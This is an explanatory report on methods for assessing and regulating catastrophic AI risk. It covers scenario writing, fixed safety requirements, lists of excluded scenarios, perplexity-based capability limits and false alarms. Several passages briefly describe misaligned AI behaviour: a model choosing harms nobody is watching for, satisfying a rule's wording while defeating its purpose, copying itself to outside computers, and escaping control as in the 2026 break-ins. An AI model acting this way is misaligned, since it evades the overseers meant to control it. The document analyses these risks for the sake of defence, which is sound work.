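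Carpenter and colleagues write an AI example in the same style. A terrorist uses an AI model to help make a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars, and 5,000 people ride in them before the system shuts down. Because the story has separate steps, readers can ask where someone could have stopped the attack. The AI company might have noticed the request, security agencies might have checked laboratories for missing materials, or the city might have warned passengers. This use of the story does not depend on the underwriters' estimates, and it may be the most valuable part of the method while those estimates are poor.

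Publishing the scenarios would help every company and agency that faces the same danger, but it could also help criminals. A misaligned AI system might also learn from them which harmful actions people are watching for and choose one that nobody had described. Under the proposal, some scenarios would therefore stay secret, although fewer people could then check them.

The writers can have blind spots too. They may keep imagining disasters that resemble earlier ones, prefer dramatic events, or concentrate on fields they know. An agency could test for this by keeping dated copies of the stories and checking how many of the next year's real incidents the writers had anticipated. The break-ins of 2026 would have been a fair test because they began with an ordinary configuration mistake, which writers looking for a brilliant escape plan could easily have missed.

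### Fixed requirements for the worst outcomes

A regulator can also require protection against certain disasters before anyone has estimated how likely they are. Touzet and colleagues compared risk management in five fields and found that all of them combine fixed requirements with estimates of probability, though the balance varies. Nuclear regulators, for example, prescribe a set of accidents that plants must be designed to withstand.

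| Field | Fixed requirement | Use of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | An aircraft must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Airlines and manufacturers rate other hazards by likelihood and severity |
| Banking | A bank must withstand a prescribed recession or market crash | Banks estimate the chance of losses of different sizes |
| US Navy submarines | Builders must document that the hull stays watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Engineers use them mainly for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |

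The submarine programme, SUBSAFE, is the strictest. Inspectors accept only facts that someone can verify by observation, measurement or testing. They do not accept a probability as grounds for certifying a submarine, because nobody can verify it. If the records for a part are missing, they do not certify the submarine, no matter how good the work was or who did it. Different groups control the design, the materials, and the building and testing, so that each can check the others.

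Touzet and colleagues argue that AI needs both kinds of rule, and that for some harms the probability "must be zero". No fixed requirement in the table achieves that, because a fixed requirement guarantees a result only against the failures it specifies. The aviation rule, for example, covers the loss of one engine, so an aircraft that passes can still crash if it loses all of them.

Even that is hard to achieve with current AI models. Engineers can calculate how a hull responds to pressure because they designed it and know the physics. But developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers to fit data, and they cannot fully explain how the result works. A general-purpose model can do so many things that nobody can list every credible accident. It may satisfy the wording of a safety rule while defeating its purpose. Testers cannot safely stage a real loss of control to see whether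 the safeguards hold.

Touzet and colleagues conclude that governments and companies should urgently fund research into provably safe AI systems and into methods for understanding existing models. That research may take longer than developing dangerous models. In the meantime, a regulator could set fixed requirements for the equipment around a model, which engineers do understand. For example, it could require a developer to show, before every dangerous test, that the test computers have no physical connection to the internet. An inspector could check this without understanding the model. Such a rule would probably have prevented the break-ins of 2026.

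This kind of rule offers less protection once customers are using the model, because many products need internet access. Developers can still limit which accounts a model can reach or how much money it can spend, but each limit makes the product less useful, and competition gives companies a reason to relax the limits.

### Reporting what an assessment leaves out

The IPCC's 2007 sea-level range excluded faster ice flow, but the report stated this, so other agencies could add their own allowance for it. An AI developer could help readers in the same way by listing the scenarios it considered but left out, with the reason for each. Jackson and colleagues want developers to disclose their assumptions and evidence, though they do not ask for such a list. The table shows examples of possible entries.

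| Excluded scenario | Reason for leaving it out | What would bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs use AI to shut down a power grid | Judged beyond their ability | A novice completes a similar attack in a controlled trial |
| A model copies itself to outside computers and keeps running | No method for estimating the chance | A model completes most of the steps in a test |
| Millions of small frauds add up to a very large loss | The assessment covers single incidents only | Incident reports show total losses rising quickly |

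The reasons for excluding a scenario matter because they call for different responses. A reader can dispute a judgement about ability with evidence. If the scenario was excluded because there was no method for assessing it, the reader knows that the exclusion is not evidence of safety.

The IPCC's experience also shows how such a list can fail. Readers copied the two numbers and dropped the warning. A developer could make that harder by putting the exclusions into the headline result, for example "at least 1%, not counting loss of control". Jackson and colleagues list a related problem for research, which is how to decide whether an estimate is a lower bound, a central value or an upper bound. Developers might also fill the list with so many remote possibilities that nobody reads it, or use it as legal cover for dangers they should have studied. Limiting the list to ten entries, in order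 of severity, would reduce the padding, but reviewers would have to deal with the use of the list as legal cover.

In the last column of the table, developers state in advance what would change their minds. The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested recording each assumption in a risk model, along with its evidence and how confident the modellers are in it. They thought developers should revise an assessment when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, or a test result that contradicts an assumption. With a fixed yearly review, a company can rely for months on a conclusion that is no longer true. But a company that chooses its own conditions for revising an assessment can choose ones that are unlikely to be met, and staff may not be checking when one is met.

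Ranking scenarios by severity as well as likelihood, as the Royal Academy of Engineering advised for British emergencies, would keep rare disasters from falling to the bottom of the list. Banks have two useful measures for this. "Value at risk" is the loss that a bank will not exceed on, say, 95% of days. "Expected shortfall" is the average loss on the other 5%. In the earlier example, a hazard causes a loss of 1, 5 or 200 with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. The value at risk is 5 and the expected shortfall is 44. If the worst loss grows from 200 to 2,000, the value at risk is still 5, but the expected shortfall rises to 404.

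Neither measure helps if nobody can estimate the 1%. For such cases, Touzet and colleagues describe a coarser method by Wisakanto and colleagues, which uses broad bands of likelihood and six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic. Unlike California's law, these levels would distinguish an attack that kills 60 people from one that kills 60 million. Assessors would still have to choose a likelihood band for each scenario, and two reasonable people could differ by several bands on loss of control.

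All these rules work better if someone outside the company checks the result. METR's reviews of Anthropic show that outsiders can find weaknesses, but also that a developer can leave the most informative evidence out of what is published. A reviewer whom the developer chooses and can drop has a reason to be lenient. The workshop participants wanted to bar an organisation from auditing a developer it also works for, and Jackson and colleagues suggest studying whether to assign reviewers at random.

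Some evidence is too dangerous to publish, such as the details of a workable attack. The participants suggested sharing a risk model's main findings widely, but showing detailed scenarios, parameters and parts of its structure only to trusted technical bodies. They also wanted legal protection for anyone who reports a danger in good faith before there is a fix, since a company that fears a lawsuit may prefer not to write the danger down. One model is aviation, where NASA runs a reporting system as an intermediary because airlines hesitated to share safety information with their regulator.

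Several participants liked the idea of an international body that would compare many risk models, as the IPCC does for climate change, but they knew such a body would have weaknesses. Governments can push a consensus body to accept cautious wording, and AI companies would have strong commercial reasons to do the same. Outside reviewers may share the developer's assumptions, especially if both come from the same small field. A reviewer from public health or banking would know less about AI but might question a scenario that everyone else takes for granted.

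### A limit based on how well a model predicts text

Governments could avoid some of these judgements by tying restrictions to a number that anyone can measure. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, a company could pass each limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested defining the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

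Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model gives a probability to every possible next word. To calculate perplexity, a tester divides 1 by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity.

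The measure is attractive because developers can calculate it with little compute during training, before anyone has used the model. It also changes smoothly, while many tests of dangerous abilities stop being informative once every new model gets nearly full marks.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for completing tasks instead of predicting text, so it can become much better at acting on its own while its perplexity stays the same.

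Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but his first objection fits what is known about recent progress. Todd names four sources of that progress: training on more text, reinforcement learning, giving models more time to work on each problem, and better software for using them as agents. Perplexity mainly reflects the first. If companies agreed to a limit based on perplexity, they could keep advancing through the other three with little change in the agreed measure.

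Averages can also obscure dangerous changes. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 8, and one word in 100 of the test text comes from technical passages that matter for building weapons. A new model raises the typical probability of the correct word in those passages from one in 50 to one in five but is no better elsewhere. Its perplexity falls only from 8 to about 7.8. The change that matters most for safety barely affects the average, much as a rare disaster has little effect on a median.

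A company could also game the measure by training a model to predict the test text slightly worse without losing any useful skill. Keeping the text secret would make that harder, but a company could still make its model's predictions vaguer in general.

Despite these problems, perplexity could still be one trigger among several, since a sudden fall would be a good reason to look more closely at a model. Treating a model above the floor as safe would be dangerous, because a regulator would then be judging what the model could do only by the part that is easiest to measure. Companies and regulators could add limits on how long a model can work without help, and on how well it does in tests of hacking and biology. They could also let a reviewer call for a pause by giving written reasons, even if the model has not crossed any numerical limit. That would cover dangers nobody has designed a test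 for, though it would also bring back the disagreements that the numbers were supposed to avoid.

### False alarms, false precision and present harms

Every added trigger increases false alarms. If a safe model has a 5% chance of setting off any one trigger, and the triggers are independent, it has a 23% chance of setting off at least one of five. Suppose one in 50 new models is dangerous and the triggers catch them all. Out of 1,000 models, regulators would stop 20 dangerous ones and about 220 safe ones. The system is worth having only if the average harm from a dangerous model is more than about 12 times the cost of a stop.

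A catastrophe passes that test easily, but false alarms also make people less willing to listen. After newspapers mocked NASA for warning of an Arctic ozone hole that did not appear, the agency became more reluctant to give early warnings. Regulators could limit the harm from false alarms by responding to a trigger with a quick outside review first, and stopping a model only if the review finds a problem.

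Precise-looking numbers cause a different problem. The bow-tie study shows how 1,000 simulated runs can turn a set of guesses into a result with a decimal point and a narrow margin. The workshop participants suggested combining several weak sources to get at least the order of magnitude right. A company could follow that advice by reporting that a risk lies between 1% and 30%. Many decisions would be the same at either end of that range, though it looks less impressive than 12.8% and managers may be tempted to ignore it.

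Attention to extreme scenarios can also draw people and money away from harm that is already happening. A scale that ranks dangers by severity will always put human extinction above a biased hiring system or a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. Jackson and colleagues leave job losses and algorithmic bias out of their research agenda, and dark speculation deliberately excludes risks that grow slowly because it is designed to find sudden losses. If regulators relied on these methods alone, they would consider extreme scenarios but miss gradual or less severe harms.

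AI governance bodies could give present harms a separate budget and a separate list, so that they do not compete with unmodelled scenarios for places in one ranking. Some measures also address both. A system for reporting incidents helps people whom AI is harming now, and it can reveal a new kind of failure before it causes a much larger loss. Staff would need to record incidents that fit none of the existing categories, because a form with a fixed list of harms would miss the cases that nobody had expected.
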